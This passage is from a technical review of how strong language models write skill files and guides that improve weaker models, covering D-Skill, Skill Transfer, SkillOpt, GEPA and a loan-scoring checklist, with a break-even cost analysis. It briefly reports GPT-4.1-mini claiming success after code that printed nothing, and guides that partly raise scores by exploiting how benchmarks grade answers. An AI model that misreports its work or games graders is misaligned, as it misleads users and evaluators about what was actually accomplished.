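Company rules can pass between models in the same way. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested their company's memory system on requests from simulated bank customers, which depend on rules scattered over roughly 700 policy documents. When Claude Sonnet 5 failed a task, it was shown the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". With Claude's rules, the open-weight Mistral Large raised its success rate on the same tasks from 6.4% to 28.9%.

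Mistral could search all the policy documents in both conditions, so it benefited from having the relevant rule picked out for it. But the rules came from the correct solutions to the same tasks Mistral was tested on. The result shows that a model can use another model's notes on a case, but it does not show how well the notes would work for new customers. Knowing the rules also doesn't ensure success. Even with the necessary documents placed directly in the prompt, the best models in the benchmark's original tests succeeded only about 40% of the time.

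### Habits

Opus's score on spatial puzzles rose from 0.820 to 0.900 when it read its own entries. Because Opus had written down the method itself, the entries probably helped by prompting it to use the method every time, rather than by teaching it something new.

In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) had small open-weight Qwen and Gemma models answer problems both directly and after a long stretch of reasoning. They collected the problems on which reasoning changed a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse. GPT-5.4-mini explained what had made the difference in each case, and GPT-5.4 condensed the explanations into a short piece of advice for the small models to use on new problems.

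In one task, the student must predict whether a program will crash and with what error. One program checks whether each item in a list is less than zero. If the list contains text, Python stops with a TypeError, but the student predicted no error when it answered directly. With advice to trace the program on the actual input and check the type of each value, it got the answer right.

Faisal and colleagues report that the advice helped many of the small models. Advice drawn from one model's errors sometimes helped another model too, as with predicting crashes and writing code. It did not help other models predict a program's exact output, perhaps because that requires carrying a calculation through to the end.

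Much of the advice came from problems the student had already solved by reasoning for longer. The advice could therefore prompt the student to sooner use abilities it already had, but the method isn't designed to give it new ones.

### Long calculation

Instructions help least when a model already has the right steps but makes mistakes carrying them out. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models two numbers and a complete list of arithmetic steps, such as "add the first two values" and "multiply the result by the second", and asked for the final value. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95 steps.

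Large numbers explain only part of the decline. When every value stayed below 100, accuracy still fell from about 60% to 34%. Some of the wrong answers were cases where the model gave no answer in the required format. But in the models that showed their work, the share of steps completed before the first error also fell, from 89% to 28%. The largest models declined too, and Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, lost more than 55 points. Panda and colleagues did not test closed frontier models, and the models they tested had no tools.

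Models from early 2025, including closed ones, had the same problem in an earlier experiment. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 began to fail at about 8 disks, which take at least 255 moves. They failed at roughly the same point even when the prompt included the full solution method.

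The instructions probably contained nothing new for strong models, which already knew the method. A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), describes a small test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other closed models had to write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. Listing all 32,767 moves would exceed the original experiment's limit of 64,000 tokens even at two tokens per move. The models wrote correct programs with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The token limit does not explain the failures at 8 disks, but the test shows that the models understood a procedure they couldn't reliably carry out move by move.

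A teacher can therefore pass on a long calculation by putting a script in the skill folder, as GPT-4 did when it wrote functions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This works only if the student's harness can run the script and the student can call it correctly. When Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4's function for scheduling meetings to different students, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved every problem, while ada, a much smaller OpenAI model, solved none.

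## Fitting the instructions to the student

Opus's notes on spatial puzzles helped Haiku but not Qwen. Opus wrote the notes without seeing either student's attempts, so it had to guess which steps to spell out. In several methods from 2025 and 2026, a model instead reads traces of the student's attempts, works out where they went wrong, and writes or revises the instructions accordingly.

### D-Skill: two attempts at the same task

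*D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, October 2026) compares a teacher and a student on the same tasks and turns the differences into a skill file. The practice tasks come without answers. The teacher and the student each attempt every task once without seeing the other's work, and the harness saves their actions and the results.

A third model, the analyst, then reads both traces of a task together. It compares what each model looked at before acting, how it chose its actions, how it reacted to errors and how it checked the result. Yuan and colleagues instruct the analyst not to judge whether either attempt succeeded. For each pair, it writes at most three lessons. Each lesson describes a difference, cites the evidence for it, and gives one instruction that would apply to other tasks, along with a check the student can carry out as it works. One lesson may instead describe something the student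 already does well and should keep doing.

Finally, a merging model takes the lessons in batches. It turns each lesson into a proposed edit to the skill file, removes duplicates, settles conflicts and applies the remaining edits before starting the next batch. The student then has the finished file in its context whenever it works on a new task.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task:

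- SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks that people have checked. The models practised on 99 and the test used 200 others.
- ALFWorld, a simulated household in text, where an agent might have to find a mug, clean it and put it on a shelf. The models practised on 57 games and the test used 134.
- Chess puzzles, which count as solved only if the model finds every move. The models practised on 100 puzzles and the test used 200. They could use tools that list undefended pieces or possible replies, but no chess engine.

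The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight student with 35 billion parameters.

| Task | Teacher | Qwen alone | Qwen with the guide | Teacher | Gap closed |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 89% |
| Spreadsheets | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.0 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 85% |
| Household | GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.0 | 83.1 | 84.7 | 94% |
| Household | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 86% |
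| Chess | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.8 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 88% |

Each guided score averages six runs, two for each of three separately produced guides. Their standard deviations were at most 3.6 points, small compared with gains of 14 to 45 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small closed student model, gained about as much as Qwen on spreadsheet and household tasks.

In the rows with GPT-5.6 Terra, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the guide, doing both the analysis and the merging. Terra, the closed teacher, contributed only a record of its actions, which was enough. In the chess experiment, the closed model Claude Sonnet 5 did the writing.

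The published extracts from the chess guide contain little about chess. They advise the student to stop repeating analysis it has already written, drop a move once its own calculation has refuted it, and play a winning move once it has confirmed the facts behind it. These are habits in the sense of the previous section. Yuan and colleagues say a guide can improve planning, checking and tool use, but cannot make a model calculate more deeply than it already can.

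### The teacher's own guide

Yuan and colleagues gave the spreadsheet and household teachers each an existing skill, so that the teacher would be clearly stronger than the student. They removed the skill's text and the teacher's reasoning from the traces before the analyst read them. But a teacher's actions contain evidence of the rules it follows, and D-Skill may have partly reconstructed the skill from that evidence.

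The experiment does not include the obvious control of giving the student the teacher's skill directly, or a score for the teacher without that skill. It therefore doesn't show how much of the original gap came from the skill rather than the teacher, or whether D-Skill does better than copying the teacher's skill. The chess result avoids this problem because the chess teacher had no such skill, but the gap there was only 16 points.

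A different experiment, in *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the document could matter a great deal. On the original SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.5 scored 41.8 unaided and 80.7 with a skill file tuned by the paper's method. If Terra behaves similarly, its score without its skill would be much closer to the student's than the table suggests.

One rule in D-Skill's spreadsheet guide may account for much of the lift. The rule is to avoid writing a formula such as a VLOOKUP into a cell, because the grader checks for the computed value. Python programs usually save a formula as text, and the cell has no value until a spreadsheet program recalculates the file, so a student can write a correct formula and still fail. Yang and colleagues' method found the same rule independently, and it appears in the tuned file for GPT-5.5.

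The rule reflects how the benchmark marks answers more than how to work with spreadsheets, since a person might well prefer a formula that updates itself. It was also easy for the analyst to find, because for each spreadsheet task the analyst saw which cells the grader would read and what each model had left in them. It did not see the correct values, but it could see when the teacher had left numbers and the student had not.

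### What the teacher's traces add

Yuan and colleagues also ran D-Skill with some of the traces missing. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher, and with the same analyst, lesson format and merging procedure, the Qwen student scored as follows on spreadsheets:

| Traces the analyst read | Score |
| - | - |
| none (student unaided) | 28.0 |
| student's only | 47.7 |
| teacher's only | 56.3 |
| both | 71.7 |

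A strong analyst that read only the student's attempts still raised the score by almost 20 points. Reading only the teacher's traces raised it somewhat more, and reading both raised it the most. A teacher's trace contains many good practices, but the student may already follow most of them. Comparing the trace with the student's attempts shows which ones the student lacks.

How the analyst works seems to matter as much as what it reads. D-Skill's merging procedure comes from an earlier method, Trace2Skill, which writes a skill from one model's traces. When Yuan and colleagues gave Trace2Skill the teacher's traces and had the teacher write the skill, Qwen scored 34.2. Qwen scored 56.3 with the guide that D-Skill's analyst wrote from teacher traces alone.

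The analyst also has to be a strong model. In the chess experiment, the student scored 39.0 when Sonnet 5 did both the analysis and the merging, and 34.3 when Qwen did the merging. With Qwen as the analyst, the student scored 31.1 or 32.6, depending on which model merged the lessons. Qwen found fewer sound lessons in the traces and explained the differences less clearly. A user needs the strong model only briefly, since the analyst reads each pair of traces once. The distillation for spreadsheets cost a few dollars.

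Fine-tuning is the usual alternative, and Yuan and colleagues tried it on the same student with the same DeepSeek traces. After one pass through the spreadsheet traces, the version trained on the teacher's actions scored 49.5, and the version trained on its actions and reasoning scored 55.5. The student given the D-Skill guide in that comparison scored 75.5, although the average over three guides was 71.7.

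The lead shrank with more training. Over the next four passes, the version with reasoning reached 72.3 on spreadsheets, about level with the average guide, and 86.6 on household tasks, above the average guide's 84.2. The version trained on actions alone peaked at 64.5 on spreadsheets and 83.2 on household tasks. That version is more relevant to closed teachers, because their owners usually withhold the raw reasoning.

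The experiment is weak evidence that written instructions generally work better than training, because fine-tuning had only 99 and 57 traces, while D-Skill also had the student's traces and a strong analyst. It does show that a small set of traces can be more useful for an analyst to read than as training data.

### Skill Transfer: repairing an existing guide

Many skill files already exist, and most of their authors tested them on strong models. Lan, Wang and colleagues adapt such a file to a weaker model in *Skill Transfer* (November 2026). They suspect that a strong model silently adds steps the file leaves out, such as inspecting a workbook before editing it, while a weak model follows the file and skips them.

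Both models receive the same skill and attempt up to 20 practice tasks. The method discards any task that the strong model fails to solve in five tries. Another model then reduces each trace to a list of steps and gives every step one of six roles (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other) and a short, more specific label. It labels both traces together so that the same action gets the same name in each.

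The method then measures how far apart the two lists are by lining up their steps in order, in the way that gives the lowest total penalty. A pair of steps adds nothing to the penalty if the role and the label both match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the label matches, and 1 if neither does. A step left without a partner adds 1. The distance is the total penalty divided by the number of steps in both lists.

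Suppose the strong model inspects a workbook, edits it, reads back the edited cells and saves, while the weak model edits, runs an error check and saves. The inspection has no matching step, which adds a penalty of 1. The two checks have the same role but different labels, which adds 0.5. The other pairs add nothing, so the distance is 1.5 / (4 + 3), or about 0.21. In Lan and colleagues' own example, each model takes five steps and the lowest total penalty for any alignment is 4.0, so the distance is 4.0 / (5 + 5) = 0.40.

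A distance of 0.40 is most of the way to 0.50, which is what two five-step lists with nothing in common would score. Lan and colleagues divide by ten because leaving all ten steps unpaired would cost 10. But pairing two completely different steps costs 1, while leaving both unpaired costs 2, so the lowest-cost alignment would pair all the steps, for a total of 5.

The distance gives only an overall measure of disagreement. To decide what to change, a diagnosing model looks for five kinds of gap, each with its own repairs:

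| Gap | Repair |
| - | - |
| The student leaves out a step | Add a required step and say when it is complete |
| The student does the step, but badly | Sharpen the instruction, forbid the shortcut, or make the student stop when a result is wrong |
| The student takes an extra step that fails | Forbid it |
| The student takes the steps in a different order | Reorder the instructions |
| The student does not open a skill that the teacher used | Extend that skill's description |

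The diagnosing model groups gaps that recur across tasks, and a patching model edits the skill to address them. The student then retries the practice tasks with the edited skill, for up to six rounds. Lan and colleagues keep whichever version scores best on 30 separate tasks.

One practice task shows why several rounds may be necessary. GPT-4.1-mini had to rebuild a spreadsheet with fixed totals. It checked its work with a script that recalculates formulas and reports errors, but the spreadsheet had no formulas, so the script could not have found any errors.

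The first patch made such recalculation more common, but students still did not properly check their work. On one task, GPT-4.1-mini ran a line of code that printed nothing and then reported success. On another, it checked cells D4 to G4 instead of D3 to G3. The next patch therefore required the student to reopen the saved file and read back the cells named in the task, several edited rows, and one row or cell that should not have changed.

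### Results for weak students

Lan and colleagues used the original SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA (questions about old US Treasury bulletins) and DABench (data analysis on tables). The teachers were GPT-5.4 for the GPT students and Qwen3.5-122B for the Qwen students. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed.

| Student | Test | No guide | Original guide | Adapted guide | Teacher with original guide |
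| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| GPT-4.1-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OfficeQA | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | DABench | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OfficeQA | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | DABench | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | SpreadsheetBench | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 | 59.5 |
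| Qwen3.5-2B | DABench | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 74.0 |

In six of the eight cases, the student did worse with the original guide than with no guide. The same guides helped the teachers every time. Installing a popular skill file on a small open model may therefore make it perform worse.

The adapted guide beat both the original guide and no guide in all eight cases, but much of its advantage over the original arose because the original had lowered scores. Qwen3.5-2B passed 19.3% of tasks with no guide, 7.3% with the original and 22.0% with the adapted one. With the adapted guide, Qwen3.5-4B passed 8 more tasks out of 200 than with no guide, and Qwen3.5-2B passed 4 more out of 150. These gains of 4.0 and 2.7 points closed 11% and 5% of the gap to the teacher, but they could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 3 points.

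For spreadsheets, the original guide was Anthropic's skill, which includes an instruction to always write Excel formulas instead of calculating values in Python. That is sensible for a company's financial model, but on the benchmark a formula adds a recalculation step that a weak AI model can get wrong. Lan and colleagues blame the harm on steps that the guides leave implicit, and the formula rule is another plausible cause. In the version adapted for GPT-5.4-mini, the rule depends on whether the user wants formulas or fixed values. D-Skill's guide contains nearly the opposite of Anthropic's rule.

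Every teacher in the experiment comes from the same model family as its students, and the method has not yet transferred anything from a closed model to an open one. In the Qwen runs, the 122-billion-parameter teacher also did the diagnosing and patching. The adapted spreadsheet guides also helped GPT-5.4, which suggests that even the strong model sometimes skipped some of the missing steps.

### Why the gains differ so much

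An open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters gained 45 points on spreadsheets with D-Skill, while one with 4 billion gained 4 points with Skill Transfer. Lan and colleagues point out that spelling out steps can fix failures of procedure but not a lack of ability, and a very small model probably fails more often for lack of ability. Their method can still produce large gains, since GPT-4.1-mini gained 33 points with it.

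But size is not the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues tested the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as Yuan and colleagues:

| Test | Experiment | Qwen alone | Qwen with the guide |
| - | - | - | - |
| Household | SkillOpt | 59.7 | 82.1 |
| Household | D-Skill | 59.0 | 83.1 to 84.2 |
| Spreadsheets | SkillOpt | 38.2 | 47.5 |
| Spreadsheets | D-Skill | 28.0 | 71.7 to 73.1 |

Two teams using different methods found almost the same improvement on the household tasks, so that result looks reliable. The spreadsheet improvements differ by more than 30 points. D-Skill used the checked version of the benchmark, which has fewer flawed tasks, so a good guide can plausibly achieve more there. But the unaided student did worse on it than on the original, so something in D-Skill's set-up probably penalised what the student did by default. The formula rule is a good candidate. If so, D-Skill's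 45-point improvement partly reflects how easily one instruction can fix a single mistake that loses many points.

D-Skill had other advantages. It used 99 practice tasks instead of 20. Its students always had the guide in context, while Lan and colleagues' students had to decide to open it. D-Skill also wrote a new guide, whereas Skill Transfer had to repair one that was often harmful.

### Search by score

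D-Skill never checks whether a lesson raises the score. Another group of methods checks this after every change. One model proposes a revision, the student tries it on some tasks, and the revision is kept only if the student does better.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to prompts. It starts with a simple prompt and runs the student on a small batch of tasks. A model then reads the prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler error messages. It diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool.

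GEPA picks the next prompt to revise at random from those that score highest on at least one validation task, and favours those that do so on more tasks. A prompt that has solved an unusual problem can thus contribute even if its average score is low.

In one example, the student had to write a follow-up search query after a first search had answered part of a question. The prompt grew from a single line to more than a page and came to include specific advice, such as to search for the wider region if the question was about that region and the first search had returned the population of a small parish.

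Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. Across six tasks, GEPA outperformed a reinforcement-learning method, which changes the model's weights, by 6% on average and used up to 35 times fewer practice runs. But Qwen3 8B rewrote its own instructions, so the gain did not come from a stronger teacher.

In Yang and colleagues' SkillOpt, a stronger model rewrites the student's instructions. The student attempts a batch of 40 tasks, and this optimiser, GPT-5.5 in the runs they describe in detail, reads the successes and failures in groups of eight. It proposes additions, deletions and replacements, and by default keeps at most four per step. The revised file replaces the current one only if the student scores strictly higher with it on a separate set of tasks. The optimiser also keeps a list of rejected edits to avoid repeating them. A third set of tasks is used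 for the final score.

The paper compares these tuned files with guides from other sources on six benchmarks: the spreadsheet and household tasks, OfficeQA, general question answering, questions about document images, and research-level mathematics. The table shows the average lifts for two open-weight students.

| Source of the guide | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| - | - | - |
| Human expert | −2.0 | +1.4 |
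| GPT-5.5, one attempt | about 0 | +6.1 |
| GEPA | +3.8 | +8.5 |
| SkillOpt | +9.1 | +19.2 |

The second row is the closest test so far of asking a closed frontier model to write a guide for an open one. GPT-5.5 wrote from a description of the task without seeing the student's attempts, and its guides had no effect on average for the larger Qwen model. Experts did no better, and their guide lowered that model's household score from 59.7 to 44.8. Guides helped when they were written using feedback from the student's own runs.

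Some of the gains came from learning how to take the test. On the mathematics benchmark, which is multiple choice, Qwen3.5-4B improved from 22.4 to 52.0 and passed the unaided GPT-5.5, which scored 37.6. A short file is very unlikely to have made a four-billion-parameter model better at mathematics than GPT-5.5. The file that SkillOpt produced for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark suggests another explanation, because it includes advice to prefer the strongest statement that can be justified over weaker ones that are also true.

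### Does the guide have to fit?

Researchers can also use the search methods to test how much the strong model contributes and whether a guide must fit its student. Yang and colleagues had two small GPT models optimise their own guides on two benchmarks, in place of GPT-5.5. The self-written guides kept 56% to 74% of the gain from GPT-5.5's guides. This agrees with D-Skill's finding that a guide can help a good deal without any teacher traces.

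The evidence that instructions work better when tuned for the student is mixed. A spreadsheet guide tuned for GPT-5.4 raised the score of the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano by only 3.0 points, while a guide tuned for nano raised it by 19.0. The difference was slight for GPT-5.4-mini, which gained 9.4 points with the guide for GPT-5.4 and 11.4 with its own. On the mathematics benchmark, nano did slightly better with the guide for GPT-5.4 than with its own.

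*SkillAdam* (2026) reports a wider test, in which GPT-5.4-mini received guides tuned for GPT-5.5, unchanged. With SkillOpt's guides it averaged 63.1 across six benchmarks, up from 48.9 unaided. In Yang and colleagues' own results, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 64.3 with guides tuned for it. The two averages come from different teams' experiments, so a difference of about a point means little. The guides tuned for the stronger model were about as useful to GPT-5.4-mini as the guides tuned for it.

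SkillAdam's own method adds two controls to the search. It keeps a list of known problems and of what each attempted fix did. It also allows fewer edits in the next round if the last revision helped some tasks and hurt others. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 67.8 with the resulting guides. On the benchmarks where GPT-5.5 was the student, SkillAdam beat SkillOpt by at most 2.3 points, with a single test run each. On a travel-planning test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 7 of 60 cases with SkillAdam's guide and 1 with SkillOpt's. None of these students was an open-weight model.

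In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the same model does the tasks and improves the skills, without a stronger model. Its instructions for improving skills are also a skill that it revises. A separate reviewer, which sees only the old and new versions and the supporting evidence, can reject a change. On 83 varied tasks, GPT-6 Luna passed 45.5% without a skill, 56.4% with skills that people had curated, and 60.7% with skills it had improved this way. With skills it wrote but did not test, it passed 42.9%, less than with no skill.

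Tao and colleagues also tuned one skill for three GPU-kernel problems from KernelBench, which times custom kernels. GPT-6 Luna's kernels ran at an average of 1.62 times PyTorch's speed with the skill and 1.02 times without it. The January guide to CUDA kernels never measured this kind of speed gain, but the student here was a closed model.

All these searches need tasks that software can score reliably, but D-Skill does not, which makes it easier to use on work without an answer key.

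### Agreement with the teacher

In August 2026, Pawelek showed in *Distillation by Prompt* that when there is no answer key, a student's agreement with its teacher can be a misleading measure of its performance. He wanted an open-weight model to assess loan applicants' bank statements on a lender's own computers, because sending financial records to an outside company raises privacy problems. The student came from Google's Gemma family, and the teacher was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

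Both models scored the same applications from 0 to 10 under the same written rubric. Pawelek picked out the cases where their scores differed by more than 2 and listed what the teacher had noticed and the student had missed. He turned the list into five checks that the student must make before it gives any score above 5:

- whether deposits come from an employer or from other lenders;
- whether the stated salary fits the deposits;
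- whether there are signs of gambling;
- how many other lenders are involved, with five or more forcing a score of 3 or below;
- whether money merely passes through the account.

He then tested the student on 140 applications, 37 of which had ended in a loan.

| | Same score as teacher | Within 2 points of teacher | Ranking of applicants |
| - | - | - | - |
| Student alone | 25% | 74% | 0.743 |
| Student with checklist | 50% | 91% | 0.708 |
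| Teacher | | | 0.742 |

The last column is the probability that an applicant who got a loan receives a higher score than one who did not, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The checklist greatly increased agreement, but it did not improve the student's ranking, because the unaided student already ranked applicants as well as the teacher did. The small decline in ranking could be chance.

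The student had simply been using a different part of the scale, giving mostly 7s and 8s where the teacher gave 2s and 3s, and the checklist moved its scores down. A lender whose software approves or rejects at a fixed score can then swap one model for the other without changing the threshold, but the checklist does not make the student better at judging applicants. The test is also limited because it compares the models with the decisions of human underwriters, who had information the models lacked, rather than with whether borrowers repaid.

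Pawelek also ran into a problem with choosing instructions by score, which can overstate their advantage. He tried three versions of the rubric on 50 applications with Claude Sonnet 5 and chose the best, which appeared to beat the existing system by 0.127 on the ranking measure. On 100 new applications, its lead was 0.027. A search that tries many revisions on a small set of tasks will tend to select ones that scored well by luck, so SkillOpt reports its results on tasks that played no part in the selection.

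Pawelek's most serious finding concerned the rubric, which listed bounced payments and negative balances as factors that do not predict outcomes. That conclusion came from studying each factor separately, but Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 followed the text literally and ignored the factors even in combination. After Pawelek narrowed the wording, the number of most severe warnings rose from 10 to 26 for Sonnet 5 and from 17 to 27 for GLM-5.2.

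The teacher, Sonnet 4.6, had been ignoring the faulty lines, and correcting them hardly changed its output. A student that obeyed the rubric would therefore have looked worse than its teacher. Months of comparisons between models had not revealed the error, and Pawelek found it only when he checked the scores against the underwriters' decisions.

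## What it costs and when it pays

Writing a guide costs money once, and using it can save money on every later task. Let F be the cost of writing and testing the guide, T the cost of one task when the teacher does it, and S the cost when the guided student does it, including the tokens it spends on reading the guide. The guide pays for itself after N tasks:

N = F / (T − S)

If the guided student costs as much as the teacher or more, the guide never pays for itself.

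### A worked example

D-Skill's spreadsheet guide cost $3.28 and pays for itself after about 130 tasks. According to Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna costs 0.35 cents per spreadsheet task with the guide, while the teacher, GPT-5.6 Terra, costs 2.9 cents, or 8.3 times as much. Each task given to Luna instead of Terra therefore saves about 2.56 cents.

The $3.28 covers the analyst's reading of 99 pairs of traces and the merging of its lessons, but apparently not the runs that produced the traces. A user with saved traces can skip that expense. Anyone else needs 99 teacher runs, for about $2.88, and 99 student runs, for at most $0.35, which roughly doubles the break-even point. On the household tasks, where a single teacher run costs more, the runs matter even more:

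| Task | Teacher, cents per task | Guided Luna, cents per task | One-off cost without runs | Break-even | One-off cost with runs | Break-even |
| - | - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Spreadsheets | 2.9 | 0.35 | $3.28 | 128 tasks | $6.50 | 254 tasks |
| Household | 11.4 | 2.0 | $1.51 | 16 games | $9.15 | 97 games |

Luna is a closed model, so customers who save money this way still depend on OpenAI. Yuan and colleagues give no running costs for their open-weight student, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but they can be estimated from hosting prices. ModelIndex's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows that on 16 November most hosts charged about $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens. Luna's prices are $0.20 and $1.20, according to *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (VeitB, 2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. After typical discounts for repeated text, Qwen costs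 about 70% as much as Luna for the same tokens. If it uses as many tokens as Luna, a task costs about 0.25 cents, and the guide pays for itself after about 125 tasks, or 240 counting the paired runs.

Qwen may well use more tokens than Luna. If it used three times as many, the break-even point without the paired runs would rise only to about 150 tasks. Even if the student were free, the break-even point would be 113 tasks, so the teacher's price matters far more here than the student's.

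The choice of host can affect how well a model works as well as its price. The 14 hosts that ModelIndex lists charge from $0.018 to $0.338 per million input tokens, and the lowest price moved between $0.011 and $0.026 in a single week. ModelIndex also runs five checks on some hosts, including whether the model can call a tool and follow instructions. A guide cannot help much if the host's version of the model fails to call tools. Most of the hosts checked passed only one or two of the checks, and the only one to pass all five was online 28% of the time.

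### The price of a failure

The break-even formula treats the teacher's work and the student's as equally good, but guided Luna solves 8.8 fewer spreadsheet tasks per 100 than Terra. The student saves about $2.56 per 100 tasks, so it costs more overall if each extra failure costs more than 29 cents to fix. Paying someone to spend a minute or two correcting a spreadsheet would cost more than that.

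The student looks better if software can detect its failures. The user can then give every task to Luna first and pass only the failures to Terra. This costs about 1.2 cents per task on average, less than half the cost of using Terra for everything. Many real tasks have no such check, so someone would have to build one.

### The cost of reading a guide

A guide makes every task more expensive for the student. In the experiment by Ozdayi and Wadhwa, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed an extra call to choose from Opus's entries and then read the ones it chose. The table shows the cost of 1,000 problems.

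| Task | Haiku alone | Haiku with entries | Sonnet 4.5 alone | Did the entries raise Haiku's score? |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Table matching | $2.6 | $8.9 | $10.0 | yes |
| Spatial puzzles | $3.9 | $6.7 | $11.2 | yes |
| Word grouping | $4.6 | $7.4 | $12.3 | no |
| Competition maths | $6.6 | $7.6 | $21.1 | no |

On spatial puzzles, guided Haiku beat the larger Sonnet at 60% of the cost. Opus wrote the entries for $0.75, which the saving over Sonnet repays after about 170 puzzles. On table matching, the entries more than tripled Haiku's bill, and it scored slightly below Sonnet at 89% of the cost. That saved only $1.10 per 1,000 problems. None of the four sets of entries cost more than $1.18 to write, so recovering that cost could take up to 1,070 problems. Removing about a third of the table-matching entries lowered the score and cut the bill only from $8.9 to $8.1 per 1,000 problems.

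On word grouping, the entries raised the cost by 61% without improving the answers. Running more tasks cannot recover that cost, so it makes sense to measure the improvement before calculating the break-even point.

These problems take one or two calls each, while an agent may make dozens. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the whole context, including the guide, each time. Over 20 calls, a 2,000-token guide adds 40,000 input tokens. At Luna's normal price that costs 0.8 cents, more than twice the cost of a whole guided spreadsheet task in D-Skill.

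Prompt caching makes this affordable. The provider stores the results of processing the opening part of a context, and charges less when the next call begins with exactly the same text. The guide must therefore come before anything that changes from call to call. Luna's cached price is a tenth of its normal input price, but hosts of open models differ widely in their discounts:

| Model and host | New input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | 2,000-token guide over 20 calls |
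| - | - | - | - |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI | $0.20 | $0.02 | 0.12 cents |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Parasail | $0.10 | $0.025 | 0.12 cents |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DeepInfra | $0.10 | $0.10 | 0.40 cents |

The last column assumes that every call after the first reads the guide from the cache. In practice, some calls miss the cache. On OpenRouter's marketplace page for the model, *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, the busiest host charges the cached price for about three-quarters of its input.

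Caching also explains why shortening a guide can save so little. In tests in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), shorter skills left the cost of running an agent the same or slightly higher. The cached text was already cheap, and earlier research found that agents explore more when a skill lacks details they need. *Skill Blocks* (2026) warns that counting cached tokens as new ones can badly misstate the cost of tasks with many steps.

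When a skill library is large, opening skills only when a task calls for them saves tokens. Opening the files takes extra calls, and *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) reports lower token use and better reliability but slower responses. The list of skill descriptions also adds tokens to every call. *Learning by Doing* (2026) reports that guided agents made up for these tokens on long tasks by using fewer tokens per success, while on short tasks the list used more tokens than it saved. One of its tests used a list of 62 skills.

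A good guide can make the student cheaper to run. In *SkillEvolver* (2026), writing and refining a skill cost $3.92 on average, and agents with the skill used 19% fewer tokens on new examples than agents without it. Skills from another method cost $6.97 each and increased token use.

### Guides that cost more

Methods that search for a better guide by running the student repeatedly cost much more than D-Skill. Yang and colleagues used 21 to 214 million tokens to tune each of their guides for GPT-5.5, although the finished files had at most 1,995 tokens. At Terra's price of $2 per million new input tokens, that would cost $42 to $428 per guide. Caching would lower the bill, and output tokens would raise it. At D-Skill's saving per task, even their spreadsheet guide, one of the cheapest, would need about 1,700 tasks to break even.

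An expensive guide can pay for itself quickly if the teacher is expensive to run. In *Evidence Over Plans*, Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2026) let a strong model attempt each of 86 tasks up to seven times before writing a guide. This cost between $852 and $2,126 in total, or about $10 to $25 per task. They point out that a student run can cost as little as $0.02, over 1,000 times less than this exploration, but the saving per run is smaller because a user without the guide would pay for only one teacher run. If every task took all seven attempts, one attempt would still cost about $1.40 to $3.50, and a guide would pay for itself after about seven similar tasks.

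The one-off cost should also include the guides that never worked. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a strong model wrote skills for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated scene. The median successful attempt cost $6.69. Failed attempts cost more, up to $119.70, because the model kept trying to repair them. Total spending came to $55 per working skill, which raises the break-even point about eightfold.

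### Fine-tuning or more reasoning

A fine-tuned student can be cheaper per task because it doesn't have to read a guide, but the saving is small when caching works. In the example above, the guide added 0.12 cents to a task, so if fine-tuning cost $50 more than writing the guide, it would take more than 40,000 tasks to make up the difference. A fine-tuned model may also need its own server, whereas shared hosts serve the standard version to many customers at once.

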